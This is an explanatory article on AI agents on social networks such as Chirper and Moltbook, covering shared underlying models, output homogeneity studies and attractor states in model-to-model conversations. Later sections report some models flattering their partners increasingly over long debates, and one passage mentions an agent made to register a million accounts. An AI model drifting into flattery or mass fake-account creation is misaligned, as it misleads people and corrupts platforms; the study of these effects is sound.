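# Shared underlying models and faction formation among AI agents

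## What counts as a faction, and what is an agent made of?

An AI agent is a program that sends text to a language model and carries out the action described in the model's reply. Most agents work for a person, doing tasks such as answering email or writing code. Since 2023, a few websites have also let agents post, comment, vote and follow one another, as people do on Twitter or Reddit, while humans watch. Tens of thousands of accounts on such a site may run on a handful of underlying models, such as particular versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini, which makes the population a monoculture.

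It is unclear how a monoculture affects relations among agents. Groups do appear in the data, even though agents that mostly share the same underlying model might drift towards the same subjects and tone and have little to divide over. Possible explanations for the groups include the model itself, the character an owner wrote for the agent, the site's instructions, the labels agents see on one another, and their past interactions.

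### Two networks for agents

Chirper, a site resembling Twitter, opened in April 2023. According to Analytics India Magazine, users could each create up to ten agents by choosing a handle and writing a short personality description for each, but after that they could only watch. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (Li, Yang and Zhao, 2023) explains that the site's preset prompts then had the model choose everything the account did. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) lists posting, replying, liking, disliking, following, unfollowing and searching the web among the available actions. Each agent also had a memory of its own past posts and actions. The descriptions, or backstories, averaged 192 tokens (word pieces). Of about 32,000 active agents in the study's dataset, 4,805 had no backstory, which gives researchers a natural comparison group. In May 2023 the developers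 told Li and colleagues that every agent ran on ChatGPT. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which covers the year to April 2024, instead describes a pool of model variants, so Chirper went from a strict monoculture to a looser one.

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. The site is laid out like Reddit. Agents post and comment in topic forums called submolts, and upvotes add up to a karma score. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that Peter Steinberger had released two months earlier. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison described how an agent joins. The owner sends it a link to a file of instructions, the agent signs itself up and returns a claim link, and the owner posts a tweet to prove ownership. After that, the agent periodically fetches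 a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying the site (Associated Press, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026), and Moltbook is still running under Meta's ownership. In early February the site listed more than 1.6 million registered agents, but Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz had found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, and that the researcher Gal Nagli had got his own agent to register a million accounts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) gives a more conservative figure of roughly 185,000 active agents, in a study of over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The gap between accounts and owners matters for identifying factions because a tight group of like-minded agents could all belong to one person. Nagli also warned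 that nobody could verify whether an agent or a human had written a given post. Moltbook has since added a puzzle meant to keep humans out, but a person can have an AI solve it.

### Inside one agent

The underlying model generates an agent's text. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, don't change between replies, so two agents on the same version of Claude use exactly the same parameters. Any difference in their behavior must come from the text the model receives, the software settings, or the randomness in choosing each next word.

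In OpenClaw, the model is a separate setting, and most of what distinguishes an agent is stored in a folder of plain text files. The OpenClaw documentation page *Agent runtime* lists them. SOUL.md holds the persona, AGENTS.md the operating instructions, IDENTITY.md a name and an emoji, USER.md a profile of the owner, and MEMORY.md the agent's long-term notes. When a session begins, the software copies these files into the system prompt, the standing text that comes before any conversation.

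SOUL.md is the obvious place for agents to differ, but many may share the same text because OpenClaw supplies a default that owners can leave unedited. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints this default, which opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and goes on to encourage opinions and disagreement. Willison noticed early on that Moltbook was full of agents pondering consciousness and identity. Either the underlying model or the default persona could produce this.

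Platform instructions come from the site. Moltbook's installation file has the agent add a recurring task, which is to fetch heartbeat.md and follow it. The interval was four hours or more in the copy Willison quoted from the site's first days, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) gives it as 30 minutes. Every agent that follows the routine gets the same file, including its encouragement to "be the friend who shows up". Moltbook has rewritten its instructions several times.

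The feed is another input that agents can share. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen agents on Moltbook with their own checklist. On each visit, an agent fetched the 25 newest posts, chose three to comment on, upvoted what it found interesting and followed any agent it had upvoted several times. Two agents that visit in the same minute under such a rule read nearly the same posts. The rule about following also means that a shared taste would be enough to create network links.

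All of this has to fit into the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Wilson and colleagues put it at 200,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Claude models they used, and 128,000 for GPT 5.4. When a session fills up, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. A new session starts from the files alone, and the default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* describe the agent as waking up fresh, with its daily notes as its continuity. It is hard to know how much of an agent's activity on Moltbook carries over. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that memory files do not usually hold a full browsing history. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no persistent memory across sessions, which seems too strong given that the files exist. Still, only the parts of an interaction history that the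 agent wrote down or still has in the window can affect it.

All agents on Moltbook receive the same platform instructions and largely the same feed, and large blocks of them run on the same model. Their memory files and owners' profiles differ, but their personas differ only where owners customized them. Outside researchers cannot check any of this for individual agents because the files stay on the owners' machines, which limits every field study of the site.

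### Alike, connected, or taking sides

A claim that agents have formed groups can mean that their texts resemble one another, that they interact more with one another than with other agents, or that they back their own side. Any of these can be true without the others.

For texts, the usual tool is embedding similarity. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, and compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

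$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a cosine near 0 means that they have little in common. Li and colleagues averaged the cosine over all pairs of posts by the same account and got 0.453 for Chirper agents, 0.321 for human Twitter users and 0.305 for older kinds of bot. This average measures how much an agent repeats itself, not whether two different agents sound alike. The cosine also doesn't separate friends from opponents, because two posts on opposite sides of a question share most of their vocabulary and can score high.

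A cluster is any set of texts or agents that a statistical method groups together because they are similar or because they are densely linked, such as by replies and follows. Grouping by similarity and grouping by links can produce different clusters. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of Moltbook's communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions, so agents that post in the same community mostly don't have a subject in common.

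Homophily is the tendency for similar agents to be linked, and it can arise in two ways. Agents may follow others that already write like them (selection), or they may become more alike after they are linked (social influence). Distinguishing the two requires knowing when the links and the similarities appeared, which a single snapshot of the network doesn't show. Two language model agents may also be similar because they run on the same model, in which case they would be similar even if they had never interacted.

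*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) defines factionalism as agents' tendency to organise into groups that share an identity. It counts factionalism as present only if agents agree more with peers who share their label and the network as a whole also divides along that label.

They test this in games where every agent makes a visible choice each round, such as a vote, and sends it to two peers. The weight of the link from agent A to agent B is the share of A's messages to B after which B's next vote matched the one A had sent. They divide the average weight of links between agents with the same label by the average for agents with different labels, and a ratio above 1 indicates homophily. For the other condition, they ignore the labels and use a standard algorithm to find communities from the number of matching votes.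 They then score how well those communities match the labels, from about 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect match). Both results have to pass significance tests.

Both criteria are needed because homophily is necessary for a faction but not sufficient. Suppose agents adopt a same-label peer's vote 60% of the time and an outsider's 50%. The ratio of 1.2 shows a real preference, but with so much agreement between labels, the algorithm may well find a single community, or communities that cut across the labels.

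The definition requires only that agents favour their own group, not that they be hostile to others. It also requires the researcher to name the candidate label in advance, so the test would miss a faction formed around a leader or a running joke unless somebody thought to look for it. This second limit is manageable in a laboratory but harder to deal with on Moltbook.

### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

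The rival explanations make different predictions about what will happen if a researcher tampers with one member of a cluster, or even of a proper faction.

| If the group comes from… | Swap the agent's model | Rewrite its persona | Erase its memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | It moves to the new model's group | It stays | It stays |
| Persona prompt | It stays | It moves | It stays, because the persona file loads again |
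| Platform instructions | It stays | It stays | It stays |
| Visible labels | It stays, if the displayed label is the same | It stays, unless the persona contains the label | It stays while the labels remain on view |
| Interaction history | It stays, if the memory files carry over | It mostly stays | It drifts off, unless the feed draws it back |

The rows for platform instructions and visible labels look nearly identical, so those two need separate tests. A researcher could edit the site's file and see whether every agent shifts at once, or change only the label. Erasing memory is also incomplete, because wiping MEMORY.md removes only the agent's own record of its relationships, while its old posts and followers remain on Moltbook's server.

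Wilson and colleagues come fairly close to this design, though they compared separate agents instead of altering any midway. With the model fixed at Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words across different versions of SOUL.md. With the default SOUL.md, it ranged from 92 to 216 words across five models. Changing the rules and memory gave a range of only 66 to 93 words. The persona seems to have the largest effect, but this is partly because the 9-word agent had instructions to speak rarely. The scheduled prompt also differed between conditions. The persona agents were asked to engage according to their SOUL.md, while the agents in the model comparison were simply asked to engage with the platform (except the Gemini agent, which also served as the control).

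The results for memory were mixed. Among agents that had to check each action before taking it, the one without memory posted in 11 submolts and the one with memory in 4. Wilson and colleagues suggest that forgetting keeps an agent from settling into habitual communities. But among agents free to act on their own judgement, the one without memory posted in 5 submolts and the one with memory in 8. Each condition had only one agent and the study lasted a week, so either difference could be noise. These are also all measures of individual behaviour, so they show that a persona can make an agent different, but not that it makes the agent side with a group.

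### Would one model mean one camp?

There are decent reasons to expect a shared model to limit factions. Agents on the same model have the same defaults for anything their prompts leave unspecified, and a stock persona leaves a lot unspecified. They may also share attractors, which are topics or patterns that conversations fall into from many starting points and then stay in. Developers also train most chat models to be agreeable, which should make feuds less likely.

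Evidence from Moltbook seems to support the last point. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a trained classifier to sort the relations between comments and posts, and it labelled 0.01% of them as conflict. Of 6.7 million comments, 1,084 had received a downvote. But the same classifier found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases, and in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply of its own. Agents that rarely engage with one another will rarely quarrel, whatever their temperament. The models can produce the language of dissent. Wilson and colleagues counted phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but", and found about one for every nine sentences in their default agent and one for every three in an agent with a contrarian persona. The two studies' figures are so far apart partly because a word like "but" doesn't necessarily signal conflict.

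Similarity also may not prevent agents from forming factions. Social psychologists have known since Henri Tajfel's experiments around 1970 that people favour members of their own group even when the grouping is arbitrary and nothing is at stake. Something similar occurs in language models. The mixed groups that Del Giudice and colleagues studied divided by whatever label the agents could see, including made-up colours, and did not divide when there were no labels. Those groups contained several model families, so the result does not show that copies of a single model would split. It does suggest that the difference that divides agents can come from the prompt rather than the model. If copies of one model all favour peers with their own label, that shared tendency could divide them when half are given one colour and half another.

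## How alike are the texts that different models write?

Moltbook's agents run on several model families, so shared models could explain sameness across the whole site only if the families also write alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that they do. They collected 26,000 requests with no single right answer from logs of real chatbot use, such as a request for a joke about electric vehicles, and gave some of them to dozens of models. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 answers appeared to form two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

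### Measuring similarity

Each model answers the same prompt 50 times in separate conversations. The temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, is 1, so the model samples from its own probabilities, excluding the least likely words. The within-model similarity for that prompt is the average embedding similarity over all pairs of answers from one model. The between-model similarity is the average over all pairs with one answer from each of two models.

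Similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between answers from different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues also compared answers to unrelated prompts, whose similarity was between 0.1 and 0.2. Similarity varied little with how open the prompt was, averaging 0.80 for prompts that at least one human rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers and 0.84 for the rest.

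They also looked at the most similar answers instead of the averages. From the 1,250 answers to each prompt, they picked the 50 that were most similar to one another and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 could come from one model. On average, the 50 answers came from about 8 models.

### One river, and an easy baseline

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) rechecked these results, partly with answers that Jiang's team had shared. The evidence did not support the division into two groups. A plot shows only two of an embedding's many dimensions, and in a replication with 15 mostly newer models, those two captured at most 41% of the variation. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to identify what each of 2,150 original answers, from 43 models,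 compared time to. The river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Many other images appeared less often.

If anything, this makes the time example look more uniform than the original description did. But the tail shows that models can produce other answers without any change to their training. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

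Their objection to the baseline matters more. Answers to unrelated prompts differ in subject, vocabulary and format, so almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more alike than that, whoever writes them. Suppose the average similarity is 0.1 for answers to unrelated prompts, 0.5 for different people answering the same prompt, and 0.6 for different models answering it. (These numbers are illustrative, not measurements.) The models' similarity then splits into three parts:

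$$0.6 = \underbrace{0.1}_{\text{unrelated prompts}} + \underbrace{0.4}_{\text{same prompt}} + \underbrace{0.1}_{\text{models}}$$

Of the 0.5 difference between the models and the unrelated-prompt baseline, 0.4 comes from answering the same prompt, since people who share a prompt show it too. Only the remaining 0.1, a fifth of the difference, is attributable to the models. If the models were compared only with unrelated prompts, the whole difference would be attributed to them.

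Schaeffer and colleagues had no usable human answers, so they built a stricter baseline from pairs of model answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the method for telling ideas apart, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That share is about two to three times as large, so part of the effect remains under the stricter baseline.

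This baseline isn't neutral either. People answering the same prompt would sometimes have the same idea, which would make their answers more alike than pairs chosen for having different ideas. Their styles would probably also vary more, which would make their answers less alike. In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated prompts are not a matched baseline.

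The count of 8 models is hard to interpret for the same reason. If nothing in an answer indicated which model wrote it, 50 random draws from the pool would miss any given model about 12% of the time, and so include about 25 × 0.88 = 22 models. The observed count is between the minimum of 1 and this 22, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent human writers.

The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues concluded that more variety requires changes to training, because the special sampling method had left most answers alike. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the prompt instead, and all five of their rewordings spread the embeddings out. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery worked best, raising the participation ratio, which roughly counts the independent directions in which answers vary, from 13.8 to 44.8. It was less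 clear whether the ideas became more varied. Among answers that expressed a classifiable idea, the share with the most common one fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and many more answers could not be classified.

It is still unclear whether models' answers to these prompts are more alike than people's. People have long used the river as a metaphor, so many human answers might use it too. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced a few human answers but excluded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They also leave open whether the reworded prompts lower the quality of the answers, and whether distance between embeddings reflects differences that a reader would notice.

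### Comparisons with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model answers to a different set of prompts. It took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public dataset in which about three volunteers had answered each one. Each of 23 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) then answered every prompt 50 times. Measured with the original study's embedding software, average similarity was 0.657 between different people, 0.750 between different models and 0.857 between answers from a single model.

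The gap between models and people is therefore 0.093, close to the one in the invented example, though the human baseline is much higher here. Measured from the 0.11 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for unrelated prompts, the gap is about a seventh of the total difference. That figure is rough because the two studies used different prompts. Some of the gap may come from length. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and Davey and colleagues checked the effect of length only for within-model similarity.

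*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for single words, so its comparison did not depend on embeddings or response length. The study put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models eight times each and counted exact matches. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and 46% of the answers to a request to pick any word were "serendipity". For 20 categories, the study could compare the models with earlier psychological data on what people name first. The top answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's. The gap was just as wide when each model was counted only once.

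The human answers in this comparison came from American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, so they are only loosely comparable to the models' answers. One of the exceptions shows that people also converge when they share a situation. Asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

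*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared the answers of 102 people and seven models, each from a different developer, on standard creativity tests. The answers are lists of words or of uses for an object, so shared habits of phrasing affect the results less. The models' answers were more alike than the people's, even when the instructions asked for more creativity.

These studies have different weaknesses but similar results, so texts by different models are probably more alike than texts by different people, at least for short answers to bare prompts. The size of the difference depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

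Two answers from one model are more alike than answers from two models (0.857 against 0.750), so a mixed population of agents should be somewhat more varied than a strict monoculture. Models from the same family also resemble one another. Parikh looked for each model's nearest neighbour by shared unusual answers, and for 56 of 93 models it came from the same family. About 43 would be expected from the models' general tendencies to give rare answers. The resemblance was too weak to establish for any single pair of models, which suggests it would be hard to identify an agent's model from a handful of posts.

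### Why the answers coincide

Why each model's answers vary little is a separate question from why different models give the same answers, because a model could repeat itself constantly and still differ from every other model. The proposed causes are overlapping training data, tuning on human preferences, and training on other models' outputs.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it on example conversations, and usually tune it further on judgements about which of two answers is better.

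Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that much of the sameness is already present in base models. They had three base models, from different developers, complete metaphors after a prompt that began with a chatbot-like "Sure! Happy to help." Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 most often compared it to a thief (85% and 76%). All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. In another experiment, they added one extra metaphor per topic to the fine-tuning data. When the metaphor was already the model's most common one, its share rose to between 48% and 92%. A single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, but five to seven copies of such an odd metaphor did.

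Overlapping web text is the natural explanation for agreement between base models, but Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data. Word frequency alone doesn't explain the agreement, since in Parikh's census the models' favourite was the most common word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories. Recent web text also contains a lot of chatbot output, so a base model that writes like an assistant may have learned to do so from other models' text.

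Preference tuning could narrow the range further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that human raters favour text to which base models already assign a high probability, even when the alternative is equally correct. Suppose a base model writes three rivers for every thief, and tuning on such ratings squares the odds. The tuned model would write nine rivers for every thief. The river's share would rise from 75% to 90%, though neither metaphor is better. (These numbers are also invented.)

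The evidence on how much preference tuning contributes to this similarity is mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning destroyed it. But Fortier et al. and Parikh studied open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, and found strong convergence right after fine-tuning and little change from preference tuning.

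The choice of fine-tuning data may explain the disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of Olmo 3 that share a base model. The Think version lost 62% of the base model's variety when its developers fine-tuned it on reasoning text from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It lost another 4 percentage points in preference tuning. The Instruct version, whose data came from a wider range of sources, was 38% below the base model after fine-tuning and lost another 23 points in preference tuning. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety on average.

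This fits the idea that training on other models' outputs makes a model's own writing less varied, especially when there are few teachers. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the developers built Instruct on top of the Think model, whose writing was already less varied. Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety only within each model. Still, if two developers train on text from the same teacher, their models should also write more like each other.

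*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) comes closer to tracing a shared habit to shared data. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI wrote 20,000 stories from prompts as bare as "Write a story", and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words. About half had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias. The 11 words are rare in published novels and web text. They are more common in stories in OLMo 3's tuning data, particularly the preference data, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contain any of them.

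Hamilton and Mimno think it likely that other developers used the same preference data, but outsiders can't check this. They also can't say for certain why so few stories have so much influence. They guess that tuning steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill many of the other stories, leaving the lighthouse keeper.

"Serendipity" has a similar history in one model. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never picked the word in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, even though it appears in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. This doesn't quite fit the view of Fortier and colleagues that fine-tuning only brings out existing preferences. The most plausible explanation is that pretraining gives models similar leanings, and later training exaggerates some of them and occasionally adds new ones. No study has measured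 each cause's share for Claude, GPT or Gemini, whose developers don't publish the data needed to do so.

### From isolated answers to interacting agents

Nearly all of these tests give a model a short prompt and little or no other context. An agent on Moltbook also has a persona, notes and a feed, so the results are best read as a guide to what agents write when those inputs leave the choice open. In such cases, two agents that have never interacted may well invent the same character, such as a lighthouse keeper.

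The rewording experiments suggest that persona prompts can make agents' output less alike, provided the personas differ. A shared instruction to be original may only shift the agents to a different common answer. When 44 of the models in Parikh's census were asked to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian. A default SOUL.md that encourages thousands of agents to have their own opinions could likewise lead many of them to the same opinions.

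Similar wording does not guarantee agreement. On prompts about contested topics, the Think version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of the base model's variety, as measured by embeddings. But when Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether pairs of its answers were compatible, contradictions still outweighed agreement. They could not tell whether the model was expressing a real range of positions or was just incoherent. In either case, copies of one model could sound alike and still disagree with each other.

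One round of separate answers also can't show what happens once agents read one another, because the same initial similarity could lead to different outcomes. An agent that wrote about a thief when most others wrote about a river might switch to the river after a few exchanges, or it might find the few others that wrote about thieves and stick with them.

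## Where do long conversations between models settle?

Connecting two copies of one model without a task is the simplest way to see what repeated exchange does. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, using prompts as open as "You have complete freedom". It published the results in May 2025 in the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or near-empty messages standing for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

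In 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. "Eternal" appeared in all but one. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the transcripts, but 2,725 times in one of them.

The pattern needed time to develop. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after they had discussed philosophy and thanked each other but before anything mystical appeared. In automated safety tests, where Claude had a task or a role to play, about 13% of interactions also reached the same state within 50 turns. Anthropic says nobody trained the model to do this.

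### A small bias, repeated

One proposed explanation is that both copies of the model share a slight leaning, and each reply strengthens it a little. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this to having an image generator copy a picture, then copy the copy, and so on. The series usually ends in a caricature of a Black person. A bias towards diversity too weak to notice in one copy could produce this over many.

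A toy calculation shows how much repetition can add. Score each message from 0 (ordinary) to 1 (fully mystical), and suppose that a reply keeps a share $r$ of the previous message's tone and takes the rest from a level $h$ that the model prefers:

$$x_{\text{next}} = r\,x + (1-r)\,h$$

With the invented values $r=0.9$ and $h=1$, the first reply to an ordinary message scores only 0.1, but the tenth scores 0.65 and the thirtieth 0.96. A test of single answers would measure only the first score. Over a long conversation, the score approaches $h$ almost regardless of where it starts, which makes $h$ an attractor.

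The early exits fit this account, since seven turns leave little time for a bias to build up. But the account doesn't explain why Claude would lean towards mysticism in particular, and testing it directly would require changing the bias and running the conversations again.

Later versions of Claude provide a rough substitute for that test. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported on 200 self-conversations for each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself, and half of Mythos Preview's were about uncertainty.

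The endings also changed between models. Spiritual bliss accounted for 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations but disappeared starting with the 4.5 generation. The average number of emoji per conversation fell from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of its conversations, and Opus 4.6 did so in 57%. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular talk about being unable to finish.

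So an attractor can belong to one version of a model rather than a whole family. Two agents "running on Claude" may drift to different places if they run on different versions, and upgrading an agent may change where it drifts. This is compatible with the amplification account, because different biases should lead to different endings, but Anthropic changed too much between versions for anyone to isolate a cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, has no section on self-conversations, and neither does the September card for Mythos 5.1.

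### Debates on twenty topics

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared models from different developers by having them debate 20 topics, ranging from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. On each topic, a supporter and an opposer exchanged messages for 20 turns. The system prompt placed them in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and assigned each a belief. The debaters were either copies of one model (self-play) or different models (mixed play).

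The abstract refers to seven models, but the methods section lists ten. The abstract's seven are those that took part in mixed play: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron. The self-play results also include Claude Opus 4.5, which debated only itself, and for just 10 turns, because of its cost. The other two models listed are a second Gemini and a second Qwen.

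Ko and Geiping turned every message into a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average vector for its topic. Without the subtraction, the debates about zoos would group together just because they all mention animals. A debater's endpoint is the vector of its last message.

They then asked whether each model's endpoints lie apart from those of other models. Let $W(A)$ be the spread of model A's endpoints, which is their average squared distance from their own centre. Let $d^2(A,B)$ be the average squared distance over all pairs with one endpoint from A and one from B. The separation score divides the distance to the nearest other model by A's own spread:

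$$S(A)=\frac{\min_{B\neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

Gemini Flash scores 4.08, Qwen 2.39, Claude Haiku 2.31, GPT-4o mini 2.05, Claude Opus 1.84, GPT-4.1 nano 1.81, Grok 1.55 and Nemotron 1.50. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign of separation, so all eight models meet that criterion.

The formula cannot produce a score below 1, so a score above 1 is no evidence that two models differ. The average squared distance between A's endpoints and B's equals A's spread plus the average squared distance from B's endpoints to A's centre. Dividing by A's spread gives 1 plus a term that is never negative. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. Their nearest neighbour is Gemini Flash, whose endpoints are tightly packed and lie well within the spread of theirs. A score below 2 doesn't prove that two models are indistinguishable,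 because their averages may still differ.

A second measure, the silhouette score, is more informative. It compares each endpoint's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and runs from −1 to 1. Grouping by model gives 0.066, a low score that means the groups overlap a lot, but random relabelling would be unlikely to produce one as high (p < 0.001). Grouping by topic gives −0.032, but subtracting the topic averages had already removed most of the differences that could have grouped the endpoints by topic.

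Ko and Geiping checked these results in several ways. They replaced the supporter and opposer with two neutral "discussants", and the models' paths still separated. They repeated some debates with three random seeds, and the endpoints fell in similar regions each time. They also tried a different embedding model, which gave broadly the same geometry. The first two checks compare plots by eye, so they show that the pattern doesn't depend on the assigned roles or the random seed, but they don't measure how strong it is.

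The word "attractor" fits some of these regions only loosely. If conversations on different topics settled into one pattern, they should end closer together than they began. This happened for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen. For the other five models, conversations ended further apart than they began, although the openings were already close together because they all followed a similar template.

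The clearest sign of attraction is in the content of the messages. Another language model rated each message for traits such as flattery and meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation itself). The table compares the average ratings in the first three and last three turns.

| Model | Flattery, early | Flattery, late | Meta-commentary, early | Meta-commentary, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.350 | 0.165 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
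| GPT-4o mini | 0.354 | 0.532 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.336 | 0.540 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.352 | 0.145 | 0.022 | 0.073 |
| Nemotron | 0.404 | 0.281 | 0.035 | 0.120 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.352 | 0.535 | 0.021 | 0.149 |

Five of the six models start out almost equally flattering, but by the end three of them flatter much more and two much less. Claude Haiku makes few remarks about the conversation at first and a great many later. A test of only the opening messages would have missed most of these changes, as the amplification account predicts.

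### Unequal pull

In mixed play, a model could stay near its own self-play endpoint or move towards its partner's. For each topic, Ko and Geiping draw a line from model A's self-play endpoint $s_A$ to model B's, $s_B$. They then measure how far along that line A's endpoint in the mixed debate, $m$, has moved:

$$\alpha = \frac{(m-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

A pull of 0 means that A has not moved towards its partner, and a pull of 1 means that it has moved the full distance. Claude Haiku has the lowest average pull, 0.266, followed by Qwen (0.357), GPT-4o mini (0.442), Grok (0.517), Gemini Flash (0.540), Nemotron (0.588) and GPT-4.1 nano (0.665).

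A's dominance over B is B's pull minus A's pull. Haiku's dominance is 0.54 over Nemotron, 0.51 over GPT-4o mini, 0.48 over Gemini Flash and 0.26 over Grok. Its dominance over Qwen is only 0.04, which is within the margin of error of zero. GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini, so its reputation for yielding is based on one partner.

A pull above 0 also doesn't necessarily mean that the partner had any influence, because debates vary from run to run. If a self-play debate happens to end somewhere unusual, the mixed debate will probably end closer to the model's average, which can look like movement towards the partner. Two models with the same average endpoint and the same amount of random variation would show an average pull of 0.5 without affecting each other. Ko and Geiping estimated the effect of ordinary variation on sideways movement, away from the line, but not on the pull.

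Models with erratic endpoints will therefore look more pliable than they are, which may account for some of the pull on Nemotron and GPT-4.1 nano. Erratic endpoints are less likely to explain Haiku's low score, since its endpoints were about as scattered across topics as Grok's, yet the pull on Haiku was half as large.

On average, the distance between the two models' endpoints was only 23.6% smaller in mixed play than in self-play. It shrank by 68.0% when GPT-4o mini was paired with GPT-4.1 nano, but grew by 1.3% when Grok was paired with Gemini Flash. When Ko and Geiping instead averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before comparing them, the reduction rose to 44.0%, and the dominant partner changed in 7 of 17 pairings.

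The toy equation shows why a resistant model would draw others toward its own preferred level. For example, one model might have $r=0.5$ and $h=1$, so that half of each reply comes from its preferred level, while its partner has $r=0.9$ and $h=0$. The conversation settles with the first model at 0.91 and the second at 0.82, although the second would stay at 0 on its own.

On average, models scored 0.151 higher on meta-commentary when talking with Haiku than in self-play, while no other model raised its partners' scores by more than 0.035. The transcripts suggest that this is because a remark about the conversation is hard to answer without making another one. In a debate about banning phones in schools, for example, Haiku asked whether the two models had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse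 the conversation too.

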